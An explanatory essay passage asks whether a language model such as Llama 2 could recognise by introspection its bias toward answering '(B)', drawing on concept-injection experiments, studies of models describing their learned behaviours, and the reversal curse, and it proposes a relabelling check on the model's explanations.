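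Lindsey tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using a method called concept injection. The experimenter takes the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and adds it to the model's activity while the model processes a simple, unrelated request. The experimenter then asks whether the model notices anything unusual. The text doesn't reveal the concept, so a model that names it must be drawing on its internal state. The models named the concept in at least some trials. Lindsey concludes that models can answer questions about their internal states accurately in some circumstances, but that their apparent introspection is often an illusion.

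An injected concept is probably easier to notice than a letter bias because it disturbs the model's normal activity. A preference for B is part of that activity whenever Llama 2 answers a question of this form, so asking whether anything was unusual might reveal nothing. The uncorrected mistakes that Yang and Jia studied mostly resembled correct answers internally. If a letter-biased answer does too, even a model with good access to its own state would find little sign of an error.

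A model might instead recognise the bias as a habit, without detecting it in any particular answer. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models showed some ability to identify tendencies they had learned in training. One study on this subject is *Tell Me About Yourself: LLMs Are Aware of Their Learned Behaviors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Letter bias is also a learned tendency, so this is perhaps the most encouraging evidence that a model could recognise it.

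But Betley and colleagues, as summarised by Chua and Evans, also suggest that the "reversal curse" may leave models unable to describe which features of a prompt cause a behaviour. A model that has learned that A is B often fails to learn that B is A. Llama 2 may have learned to answer "(B)" when given lettered options. To explain that answer, it would have to work backwards from "(B)" to the lettered options that triggered it.

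*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed, which seems right. Experiments that trained models to predict their own behaviour and experiments that injected concepts into models support some access, while those on models' judgements about language do not. None of these experiments asked a model about a preference for particular option letters.

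Even a correct explanation of the letter bias would not prove that a model had recognised it by introspection. In the comments under Papadatos and Freedman's post, a former tutor writes that he told his students to guess B when they had no idea, and that 38% of the answers on one test he took in 2002 were B. Language models' training data probably includes such advice, so a model asked why it chose "(B)" could repeat it and happen to be right. The experimenter can check for this by asking the same question after the model has answered with the labels (P) and (N). If the model still attributes its answer to a preference for B, even though no option has that label, its explanation is not evidence of what produced its answer.
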